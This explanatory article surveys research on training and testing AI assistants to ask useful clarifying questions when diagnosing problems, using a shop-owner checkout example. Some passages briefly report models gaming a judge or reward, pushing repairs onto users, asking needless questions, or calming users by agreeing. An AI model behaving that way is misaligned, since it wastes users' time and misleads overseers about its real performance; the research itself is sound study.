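When the researchers hid most of the clinical details, choosing questions by information gain raised accuracy by 5.7 points over unguided questions and reduced the average number of questions from 9.81 to 8.96. It raised accuracy by 26.9 points over asking no questions, so most of the improvement came from asking questions at all.

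### Answers that change nothing

A question can be useless even if its answer provides a lot of information. Suppose the assistant knows that the button's script is at fault and that one of two equally likely mistakes is responsible. Asking the owner which one it is would gain one bit of information, but if the same repair corrects both, the answer wouldn't change what the assistant should do.

The three questions in the table also compare differently when judged by the mistakes they prevent. With perfect answers, the reload and browser questions would each cut the chance of a wrong first fix from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the reload question gains more information, while the payment question would cut it only to 0.3. If a wrong fix wastes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, then after allowing for answerability, the reload question saves 5.4 minutes on average, the payment question 3.6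 and the browser question 1.8. The browser question therefore isn't worth asking if it takes 2 minutes.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built an assistant that works this way. It generates likely answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its help, and subtracts the burden on the user. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Information gain remains a useful approximation when each cause needs a different fix, as A, B and C do.

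### Solving a problem without knowing what is missing

A model that can solve a problem when given all the facts may still fail to notice which one is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, March 2025) tested this with problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact. In a simple example, Janet has some eggs and eats one, and the model has to work out how many are left. It should ask how many she had at the start. Models picked their question from a list, so their choice could be marked right or wrong.

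The models included o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On school maths, the best of them chose the right question more than 90% of the time. On logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks, none scored above 50%.

The researchers then looked only at problems that a model had solved when given all the facts. On the planning problems, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct questions from 24.5% to 33.4%. It made no difference on the logic puzzles, because GPT-4o could solve every puzzle in at least one complete version, yet it picked the right question only 27.4% of the time. So a coding agent that can easily repair a checkout might still ask the owner the wrong question.

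Newer models have related problems. Huang and colleagues extended the test to problems with several missing facts and tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On logic problems, the models almost always recognised that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time.

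A poor first question did little harm if the model followed it with a good one. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of getting all the necessary facts was then within five points of the chance after a good first question. Models were good at ruling out most candidates early but poor at separating the last few similar ones. On the logic and biology problems, they often learned more by spreading a fixed number of questions over several turns than by asking them all at once, because each answer could guide the next question. This is another reason not to send the shop owner four questions together.

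Getting the right fact doesn't guarantee a correct solution either. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, July 2026) found that models sometimes asked for exactly the right number and then got the calculation wrong. A failed solution is therefore weak evidence that the assistant asked the wrong question.

### What coding agents need and users can supply

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) studied which details matter most when agents repair software, then trained a small model called CLARITI to ask for them. They had GPT-5 remove different kinds of information from real reports about Python projects, and an agent running on Seed OSS 36B tried to solve 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the shortened ones.

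The researchers estimated how much each kind of information mattered using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the things that contributed to it. Information about the error ranked first, followed by details of how to implement the fix, the software version and the steps to reproduce the fault. Expected behaviour and outside references ranked last. The margins of error overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. The researchers argue that the detail missing most often is not the most useful one, but their table and text are inconsistent about whether error information or expected behaviour is missing most often.

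They then looked at which questions users could answer. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to have four features:

- They asked for evidence the user could share, such as an error record, and not for the program's internal order of operations.
- They asked for a precise value, such as the Python version, and not for the "optimal" version.
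- They asked for something small, such as a ten-line example, and not for a description of the whole system.
- They asked the user to run or observe something, and not to predict what would happen after a redesign.

These users were reporting faults in programming tools. The shop owner couldn't supply an error record or a ten-line script, but by the same principles the assistant would ask the owner to send a photo of the screen or try one click in a private browser window.

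CLARITI started as Qwen3 8B, a model small enough to run cheaply. It learned from 3,000 examples of suitable questions, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,000 more reports. A larger model scored each set of questions in four stages:

1. Does the report already answer them?
2. Are they specific to this report, and different from each other?
3. Can the user answer them?
4. Do they ask for the kinds of information that mattered most in the earlier analysis?

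A set of questions that failed one stage scored zero and did not go on to the next. The scoring first removed questions that asked for things the user had already said, because a model could otherwise use them to score well on answerability.

The team tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 playing the user:

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem | Answerable questions |
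|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so its main advantage was that it needed 41% fewer questions. Errors were the subject of 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. It also sometimes produced no question when the other models' questions were all redundant or unanswerable. But nearly two-thirds of its questions still failed the answerability test.

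Both stages of the approach seem to matter. Without the stage that rewards useful kinds of information, success fell to 32.0%. Without the answerability stage, it fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. But answerability probably doesn't explain that whole drop, because GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as rarely as that version's, and the agent still solved 29.6% of the problems with them.

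### Looking for evidence against the favourite

Choosing questions to confirm the leading cause is risky, because several causes may predict the same answer. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, a study from June 2026 that they have since revised, designed an agent that looks for evidence against its own favourite. Their running example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start. The agent works as follows:

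1. One part of the agent interviews the user, one question at a time, and proposes a diagnosis.
2. Another part lists rival causes from the original description alone, including "other cause". It then goes through the answers in order and adjusts each cause's weight. No single answer can more than double one cause's weight relative to another's.
3. Before it considers each answer, the agent names an observation that would count against the leading cause. If it suspects a permanent blockage, for example, normal flow once the pump is running would count against that.
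4. If an answer suggests a cause that isn't on the list, the agent can add it, but it must quote the answer.
5. If the two parts disagree, the agent asks a question on which their diagnoses predict different answers, such as whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. If they agree, it looks for a rival that it hasn't yet tested.
6. The agent keeps the interviewer's diagnosis unless it can cite an observation that favours the alternative, and a separate check confirms it.

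The agent's weights are rough scores, not measured probabilities, and it does not calculate information gain. In the tests, it asked only about things the user might have noticed in ordinary use, which should make its questions easier to answer.

The agent also separates the user's observations from their theories. It treats "The pump hums but does not start" as evidence, and "I think the non-return valve is faulty" only as a possible cause. If the shop owner wrote "the button is broken, nothing happens", the agent would record that nothing happens and treat the broken button as one possible explanation. It might then ask whether the button works on a phone that has never opened the shop, because if it does, the button can't be broken for everyone.

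Marozzo and Liò collected 303 resolved discussions from technical forums, with 8,930 posts about electrical, hydraulic and mechanical faults. They separated each original problem from the later clarifications and the reported solution. For the main test, they chose 100 cases with plenty of detail and a clear solution. A simulated user answered questions using the clarifications but never saw the solution. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the methods, simulated the user and scored the diagnoses. A diagnosis scored 100 if it identified the right part and the right fault, and about 75 if it identified only the right subsystem.

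| Method | Average score | 95% interval | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 67.3 | 59.3–75.0 | 0 |
| Compare causes, then answer | 67.5 | 58.5–76.0 | 0 |
| Compare causes and ask questions | 72.8 | 66.8–79.8 | 3.7 |
| Ask up to five questions | 72.3 | 64.7–79.5 | 5.0 |
| ReAct (alternate reasoning and questions) | 69.0 | 60.5–77.0 | 2.8 |
| Tree of Thoughts (explore branching explanations) | 61.5 | 52.5–70.0 | 2.5 |
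| Investigator | 79.2 | 72.7–83.7 | 5.2 |

The investigator did best, but its interval overlaps those of every other method except Tree of Thoughts, so its lead could be partly luck. The overlap doesn't prove that the methods are equal, especially since they all worked on the same cases. The investigator also beat the method that compares causes and asks questions by 6.2 points when GPT-5.6 Terra did the diagnosing and by 7.7 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Extra questions alone probably don't explain the lead, since the five-question method asked almost as many.

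It was easier to consider the right cause than to choose it. The investigator would have scored 89.2 if it had always picked the best candidate on its list. Tree of Thoughts considered 21 causes per case, more than twice as many as the investigator, but made the worst final choices.

The researchers also removed parts of the agent one at a time. Without the separate investigation of rival causes, the score fell from 79.2 to 72.8. It fell to 74.0 without the search for contrary evidence, 75.0 without follow-up questions, 76.0 without the final comparison and 76.5 without the ability to add causes. Removing the weight adjustments lowered the score by only 0.7 points. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that an assistant can benefit from testing rival causes even if its probabilities are rough.

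A smaller test added a plausible but wrong theory to the user's description in ten cases. The average score fell from 80.0 to 76.0, and the agent adopted the user's theory in two of the ten. The other methods weren't tested this way, so the result doesn't show whether keeping theories separate from observations made the agent harder to mislead.

Ten technically trained people also tried four of the methods on their own problems. On a five-point scale, they rated the investigator 4.5 both overall and for trust, while answering at once got 3.0 overall and 2.9 for trust. But they rated the investigator only 3.0 for speed, compared with 4.8 for answering at once. An angry shop owner might well care more about speed than these volunteers did.

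### Questions for people who lack the words

The form of a question also affects whether someone can answer it. People usually find it easier to recognise a description than to write one, so the assistant can offer a few examples to choose from. *Choose, Don't Label* (April 2026) reports a user study in which people had to show which of several computer programs they wanted. They answered multiple-choice questions slightly faster and 38% more accurately than questions that asked them to supply the correct output for a given input.

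Librarians use the same technique in the reference interview, the conversation in which they work out what a visitor needs. Taylor's "contact terminals" example illustrates the technique, but it is one librarian's recollection and doesn't show how often the technique succeeds. In the simulated medical interviews, the model's questions to the man with chest pain similarly included whether it felt like pressure, tearing or stabbing.

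For the shop owner, the choices might be:

> When you click "Pay now", does it spin for a moment and stop, do nothing, or do something else? It's fine if you're not sure.

A brief spin would suggest that the script runs and the payment company may be rejecting the request. The last sentence matters because people whose case isn't listed may pick the nearest option.

A screenshot lets the user show a problem instead of describing it. When a user reported stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for pictures of the correct and incorrect output. The judging model rated that question answerable, but rated GPT-5's question about spacing inside an intermediate file unanswerable. A picture of a button that does nothing may not show much about the script, but it could show last week's prices, which would point to an old copy of the page. The assistant should remind the owner to hide any customer details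 before sending a screenshot.

The assistant can also include a picture with its question. *Asking Multimodal Clarifying Questions in Mixed-Initiative Conversational Search* (February 2024) proposes adding images to questions, on the hypothesis that they help people give more useful answers. An assistant that can open the shop could send an image of the current checkout page and ask, "Does yours look like this?" This tests for A without mentioning stored copies or reloading.

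The assistant can also ask when everything last worked. The owner may not know what changed in the software but can probably look up the last order. If orders stopped an hour after the assistant edited the button, the script is more likely to be the cause. If they stopped on a day when nobody touched the site, the payment company is more likely to be responsible. GPT-5 asked the user with the PDF problem when it had started, and that question also counted as answerable. Timing helps in medicine too, and Wong and colleagues point out that patients often leave it out. Their system asked the man with chest pain whether he had vomited before or after the pain began.

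Finally, the assistant can restate the problem and let the user correct it. Brennan's experiments suggest that asking for confirmation also helps the two sides settle on the same words. A vague restatement such as "So you're having trouble with checkout?" is useless, because the owner can only say yes. A useful one contains a detail that could be wrong:

> You click "Pay now" and stay on the same page, and this happens to your customers as well as you. Is that right?

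The owner never mentioned customers. If the owner replies, "no, customers are fine, it's just me", the payment company is an unlikely cause, and an old page in the owner's browser is a more likely one. But a tired owner may agree just to move on, so a plain "yes" is weaker evidence than a correction.

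## How can a model be trained to diagnose well?

Ordinary preference training probably teaches models to guess. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and the model learns to write more like the one they prefer. They usually judge a reply before the user has responded to it. Suppose one reply tells the shop owner how to clear the old copy of the page, and another asks the owner to try a private window. Many raters would choose the first reply because it looks more complete, even though it is wrong half the time.

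In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (October 2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi conjectured that this is why models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous question, and one of their experiments supports the idea. They taught three small models which clarifying questions to prefer, using a scoring model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Scores for the final answers rose by 2.4 points for Llama 2 7B but hardly changed for Gemma 7B (up 0.7) and Llama 3 8B (down 0.6).

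### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

They fix this by letting the conversation run for one more exchange before anyone judges it. Several people ask the same ambiguous question but want different answers. Each replies to the model's clarifying question, reads the answer that follows, and checks whether it is the one they wanted. The model then learns to prefer whichever opening reply satisfied the most people. If a clarifying question and a direct answer satisfy equally many, training favors the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

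Suppose ten shop owners send the same message, five with cause A, three with B and two with C. Telling them all to reload the page helps five. If the assistant first asks them to run the private-window test, it can identify the five with A and treat the rest as B. That helps eight, so asking is the better choice. If the assistant instead asked for the browser version and none of the owners knew it, it would still have to guess A and would again help only five. The direct answer would then be the better choice, because it is preferred in a tie.

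In the experiments, language models played the users, each given one of the answers that human annotators had recorded for a general-knowledge question. On 1,960 test questions, models that always asked a clarifying question scored 32.8 to 36.5 out of 100 after this training. That was 4 to 6 points more than with the single-reply scoring model, and about 12 more than models that answered directly. Part of the gain over direct answers may have come from simulated users hinting at the answer they were given. The team threw out replies that contained the answer, but some hints could have remained, and scores rose even on questions with only one recorded answer.

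The method was less successful at teaching a model when to ask. Given the choice, the trained Llama 2 asked in about 56% of cases. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

One exchange is too short for most troubleshooting. Wu, Galley and colleagues (February 2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea by simulating several future turns. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user carries on the conversation, and the reply receives the average score of the conversations that follow:

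score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A question that adds one exchange but avoids three failed repairs could therefore score well, even though it doesn't solve the problem itself.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to help with documents, code and maths, and tested it with GPT-4o mini simulating the user. The baselines were the original Llama model with and without an instruction to ask questions. The table shows the CollabLLM version that did best at maths.

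| Model | Documents (similarity to the target text) | Code problems solved | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

CollabLLM also wrote 18% to 30% less text per conversation than the untrained model. Interactivity ratings rose from 46 to 92 out of 100 on documents, much more than task success, but this increase is less impressive than it looks because interactivity was part of the training score. Rewarding the model based on several future turns worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply, and the team reports that the benefits carried over to other kinds of data.

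In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The participants were writing something new, though, and weren't recovering from a recent failure.

### Why not just tell the model to ask?

Wu and colleagues found that the model they had told to ask questions sometimes asked unnecessary ones. An instruction can make a model more willing to ask, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise which requests need a question. A model that is poor at recognising them will ask almost no questions if the instruction is weak and ask nearly every time if it is strong.

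*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) measured this with Qwen2.5 7B, using questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous. As instructed, the model never asked for clarification when prompted to answer directly, and always did under a prompt called FATA ("first ask then answer"). When another prompt let it choose at each step whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 41.0% of the clear questions but only 32.9% of the ambiguous ones.

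Some stronger models can do better. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' coding experiments, a firm instruction worked well for Claude Sonnet 4 but not for Qwen 3 Coder or Llama 3.1.

Training a model to copy good examples isn't reliable either. Li and colleagues first trained their model on about 1,300 conversations that contained clarifying questions. It gave better answers afterwards but still never asked a clarifying question. This is why most recent methods use reinforcement learning.

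### Two rewards on the same conversation

The simplest of these methods uses a checklist. For *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (February 2026) removed important details from exam-style questions and listed what was missing. They call the resulting test AskBench. During training, a second language model reads the conversation and scores each turn:

- Before the last turn, the model gets −2.0 for answering, −0.8 for a question that covers nothing on the checklist, 0.8 for covering part of it and 1.0 for covering all of it.
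- On the last turn, it gets 1.0 for a correct answer, −1.0 for a wrong one and −2.0 for still asking.

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, needs no checklist. It scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer:

reward = answer score + 0.3 × G + bonus

G = ln P(correct answer, given the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

The answer score runs from 0 to 1. A fixed copy of the model supplies both probabilities, and the method keeps G between −0.5 and 2. The bonus is 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, 0 for answering a clear request directly, and −0.3 for either failing to ask about an ambiguous request or asking about a clear one.

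Suppose the shop owner's problem is B, the faulty script, and the conversation allows one question and one answer. The two items on the checklist are what happens in a private window and in another browser. The assistant asks the owner to try a private window, and the owner replies, "still nothing". That reply doubles the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.6, so G is ln 2, or 0.69, and 0.3 × G is 0.21. The assistant then correctly names the script. The table compares this conversation with four others.

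| What the assistant does | Checklist reward | CIGAsk reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the private-window test, then names B | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | 1.0 + 0.21 + 0.3 = 1.51 |
| Asks "Can you tell me more?", learns nothing, then names B | −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2 | 1.0 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Asks "Can you tell me more?", learns nothing, then names A | −0.8 − 1.0 = −1.8 | 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Names B at once | −2.0 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
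| Names A at once | −2.0 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

Training compares conversations, so only the differences within a column matter. Both rewards favour the useful question, but both can also encourage needless ones. Under the checklist, naming the right cause at once scores no better than naming the wrong one. As written, the formula also gives 0.8 again if the assistant repeats a question the owner has already answered. CLARITI avoids this problem by removing such questions before scoring.

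With CIGAsk, the assistant earns the 0.3 bonus for any question about an ambiguous request. A misleading reply subtracts at most 0.15, so the assistant still gains by asking.

### What the checklist taught

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, one on questions with missing details and one on questions containing confident false claims. They compared the two versions with larger models and the FATA prompt on 400 questions with missing details.

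| Model | Correct answers | Every gap filled before answering | Kept asking after every gap was filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| FATA prompt | 49.1% | 50.3% | 2.0% |
| Trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

The skill carried over to new subjects. Although the training questions came from maths and medicine, training on missing details raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions with missing details from 9.0% to 46.3%.

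Training on false claims had greater drawbacks. On 400 questions containing such claims, the model trained this way corrected every false claim before answering in 89.4% of cases, up from 18.8%. But it kept asking unnecessary questions in 46.3% of cases, and its accuracy was 54.8%, well below Gemini's 84.0%.

The trained models also asked about requests that were already clear. On a separate set of tasks, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, while the version trained on missing details did so 62.5% of the time and the other version 50.0%. Judging by these percentages, there were probably only about eight clear tasks, so the figures are rough. But the drop makes sense, because every training request had something wrong with it and the reward always penalized an immediate answer.

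One reason for caution is that the version trained on false claims scored 99.2% on complete medical exam questions, which can be answered without asking for more details, compared with 65.3% before training and 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Practice at correcting users seems unlikely to teach a small model that much medicine. The training questions may have resembled the test questions, or the trained model may have learned what the judge accepts, since the same judge was used for both training and testing. The results in the main table are probably more reliable, because three judges agreed on at least 96% of final answers in a sample of 50 conversations with missing details.

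### What CIGAsk taught

Qwen2.5 7B scored 58.1 out of 100 on the financial questions after training to copy examples, and CIGAsk raised its score to 79.5. In one case, a user asked for an operating loss carryforward, which the table listed for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

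Li and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn. Without the bonus, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous questions, down from 87.3%. Without G, it still asked about 76.3% of them, but its score fell to 74.4. So the model learned when to ask mostly from the bonus and what to ask mostly from G. When the model being trained supplied its own probabilities instead of relying on the fixed copy, the score dropped to 60.7, probably because the standard for a good question changed along with the model.

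The trained model also asked for clarification on 26.0% of the clear questions. Clear questions were about five times as common as ambiguous ones in the whole dataset, so if the test had the same mix, about three in five of the model's requests for clarification went to people who had already said enough. The same method did much better with Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones.

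The evidence on new subjects is more limited. The method also worked when the team retrained the model on conversations about short passages and on general-knowledge questions, but this doesn't show that a model trained on one subject will diagnose well in another. On two sets of trivia-style questions it had never seen, the model trained on financial tables answered about as well as before and asked clarifying questions only 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, so the training had at least not made it question everyone.

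### Learning what a question is worth

Because an informative answer doesn't always change what the assistant should do, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026), in *CLEAT*, measure the value of a question by trying both options. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, their method runs several continuations in which the assistant asks and several in which it carries on as it normally would. The value is the difference in average success:

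value of asking = average success after asking − average success without it

Suppose asking the private-window question leads to a fix in 8 of 10 simulated conversations, while carrying on without it leads to a fix in 5 of 10. The question's value is the difference, 0.3. If the assistant later learns to inspect the script and payment records itself and succeeds in 7 of 10 without asking, the value falls to 0.1. Because these values change as the assistant learns, CLEAT keeps measuring them during training. It also trains a small model to predict them. In use, the assistant asks when the predicted value is above zero. Otherwise it carries on as normal, and may still ask questions of its own accord.

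The team tested CLEAT with Qwen3 4B in ten settings, from travel planning to customer service, against 13 other methods. These included prompting, training on information gain and INTENT-SIM, the method that simulates what different users might mean. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, compared with 50.5% for the next best method, and 84.0% on judging whether a request was incomplete, compared with 77.5%. It also led in two settings it was not trained on, though by smaller margins.

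Most tasks went unsolved in telecom support, the setting most like the shop owner's problem. CLEAT solved 24.9% of them, compared with 24.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 20.0% for the untrained model. The 0.7-point lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller than the variation between training runs. When the researchers used information gain to choose which questions to try in training, telecom results were 2 points worse than without it, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the assistant needed for the repair.

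CLEAT can penalize each question, but the penalty is zero unless the test specifies one. Without a penalty, the assistant should ask a question even if it raises the chance of success by only 1%. A developer who used CLEAT for the shop owner would have to set a penalty that reflects how much the owner's time matters.

### Training with a limited number of questions

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026), Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues limited the number of questions directly. They hid 1 to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions and had Qwen3 8B question a simulated user to recover them. In training, the model could ask one question per hidden detail. It then wrote a full description and was rewarded by the share of hidden details it included.

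With a patient simulated user, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% before training. When neither version could ask questions, they recovered 13.6% and 14.8%, so the gain came from better questions, not better guesses. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it tended to stop too soon and recovered fewer details.

This team also ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to reproduce photographs by describing them to an assistant, and could stop answering whenever they liked. The trained assistant's pictures came closer to the originals than the untrained one's. People using it answered 2.8 questions per picture on average instead of 4.9, and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer. Limiting the number of questions doesn't stop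 a model from putting more into each one, and the shop owner probably wouldn't read a long one.

The researchers tried only image descriptions, so it's unknown whether the skill would carry over to other subjects. The people in the study could also check the photograph whenever they needed an answer, but the shop owner can't see the cause of the fault.

### When training stops a model from gathering information

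If the only reward is for the final answer, a model can improve without learning to investigate. Zou, Chen and colleagues call this problem "information self-locking" in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (March 2026). A model needs to ask good questions and use the answers well, and weakness at either prevents training from correcting the other. If the model uses answers badly, good questions don't lead to more success, so training doesn't reinforce asking them. If it asks poor questions, it gets few useful answers to practise on.

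The researchers demonstrated this in simulated medical interviews by replacing every reply from the patient with "Unknown" and measuring how much accuracy fell. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 41.25% to 30.5%. Afterwards, it fell from 61.0% to 55.5%. The trained model was more accurate, but it depended about half as much on the patient's replies and kept its first judgement more often. A shop assistant trained this way might learn that an old stored page is the most common cause, then ask the owner a question but give that diagnosis whatever the reply.

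A remedy called AREW adds simple labels within each conversation. A question is labelled good if it draws out new information and bad if it doesn't. After each reply, the model outputs its confidence in each possible answer, and that step is labelled good if confidence in the correct answer has risen. Training then shifts credit from the bad steps to the good ones.

On a troubleshooting test based on FloDial's flowcharts, Qwen2.5 7B solved 13.3% of the hard problems before training and 21.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Labelling the questions raised this to 36.0%, and also labelling how the model used the answers raised it to 42.3%. The labels don't need to be perfect, since the model still solved 30.3% when one in ten of the question labels was deliberately reversed. But if any question that brings new information is labelled as good, pointless questions can be too, such as asking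 the shop owner which payment company they use when the assistant could look it up.

In a telecom support test, ordinary training led to a different shortcut, in which the model increasingly had the simulated user carry out the repairs and used its own tools less. This worked for some tasks, but not for those that only the assistant could fix. AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 after the same amount of training. An assistant with the same habit would make an angry shop owner check a list of settings that the assistant could have checked itself.

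### Simulated users who answer too readily

All these methods train with simulated users, and most of those users are unusually helpful. They know exactly what they want, reply at once and tell the truth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a cooperative user. Their simulated user withholds details when a question is vague, which makes vague questions less useful, but it always knows the answer to a precise one.

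In training, simulated users can answer almost any question. A simulated shop owner can give their browser version as easily as they can describe a button, so a model may learn to ask for the version first, even though a real owner may not know it. CLARITI's training partly addresses this by checking whether the user could answer.

A model trained with an unreliable simulated user learns to ask less, because asking helps little when the answers are often wrong. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with the much smaller Qwen2.5 3B, which often misreported what the user meant. It replied correctly in only one of the eight conversations they checked by hand. In one, it answered "Research and development" when the user meant selling and administrative costs. The model trained with this user asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions instead of 87.3%, and its answer score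 fell from 79.5 to 67.7.

### What would training for upset users need?

None of these methods trains on angry users. Pranav M R and colleagues come closest, with impatient simulated users who stop answering at an unpredictable point, after about two-thirds of the questions on average. Training with these users gave no clear benefit. When tested with impatient users, the model trained with them recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users. The simulated users showed impatience only by stopping early. Their replies did not become shorter or angrier, and good questions did not keep them answering longer.

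Real users' patience probably depends on how the conversation is going. People in the photograph study answered fewer questions from the better assistant, and the researchers suggest they stopped once they felt they had conveyed enough. An upset person may also stop because they have given up. In training, the chance that the user quits could rise after a repeated question or a failed fix and fall after visible progress.

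The best choice for the model to learn can depend on how many users quit. In the earlier example, asking led to a fix in 80% of conversations and carrying on without asking led to one in 50%. If 40% of owners quit when asked, asking leads to a fix in only 48%, and the assistant should carry on. A model can't learn this if it has practised only with patient users. The reward must also count an abandoned conversation as a failure, or the model may assume that an owner who leaves has no further problem.

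Developers could fairly easily add terse replies by having the simulated owner say "no", "idk" or "i already told you", or answer only the easiest part of a compound question. Angry replies need more care. Developers could write calm and angry versions of the same facts and reward the model for reaching the same diagnosis from both, while still letting it use facts such as a failed earlier fix.

AskBench trains models with users who confidently state false claims, but in the published example the user accepts the correction immediately ("Oh, I see"). A frustrated owner might insist that they are right, or say that they have cleared the stored page when they haven't. To teach a model to handle this, the simulation has to keep the true cause separate from what the owner reports, and reward the model for finding the true cause. The owner should also be wrong only some of the time, since the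 experiment with the unreliable simulated user suggests that too many false replies would teach the model to stop asking.

A reward based on whether customers can pay, minus a penalty for the owner's time, would be safer than one based mainly on whether the simulated owner calms down. A model could calm the simulated owner by apologising and agreeing, and training for warmth has already made other models less accurate. Only tests with real people can show whether simulated anger resembles real anger closely enough for this training to work.

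## How can diagnostic conversations be tested?

An assistant can ask a sensible question and still fail the user, for example by ignoring the answer. Developers therefore need to test whole conversations and measure at least five things separately:

- whether the user's problem went away
- whether the assistant identified the right cause
- whether it asked when it needed to and refrained when it didn't
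- how many questions and wrong attempts the user had to put up with
- how the user felt afterwards

A problem can go away without a correct diagnosis, for example if the assistant applies the fixes for all three possible causes at once.

A single number can also hide large differences. Suppose ten shop owners send the same message, five with an old stored page (A), three with a faulty script (B) and two with a rejected payment request (C). One assistant starts with the private-window test, while another tries the fix for A, then B, then C. As before, a question takes 2 minutes and a wrong attempt wastes 20.

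| | Tests first | Tries each fix in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Questions asked | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong attempts | 2 | 7 |
| Average time lost per owner | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |

The two assistants have equal success rates, and the worse one scores better on number of questions. The success rates are equal only because the owners are very patient. If owners leave after a second failed fix, the assistant that tests first still solves all ten problems, but the other solves only eight.

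### From single questions to whole conversations

Early tests covered only a small part of a diagnostic conversation. In 2024, Zhang, Qin and colleagues built CLAMBER to test whether a model could recognise an ambiguous request and write a suitable clarifying question. It did not test how the model used the answer or when it stopped asking questions.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) also tests how a model handles the user's reply to a clarifying question. The researchers collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question, and had language models write six kinds of reply: precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong, and refusing to say more. The model under test then had to choose between asking again and answering. Answering counted as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking again after the other four.

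The study tested GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The table shows how often four of these models chose correctly.

| Model | Precise reply | Vague reply | Contradictory reply | Refusal | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 35.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.8% | 67.7% | 72.5% | 59.8% | 74.7% |
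| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 14.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 40.7% | 72.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B have almost the same average, but Claude often kept asking people who had already given a precise answer, while Qwen more often answered too soon. The refusal column is the most relevant to "just FIX IT", and Gemini asked again in 85.5% of those cases. Some of these extra questions may have been reasonable, because the researchers based the correct choice on the type of reply and did not check whether each request still lacked necessary information.

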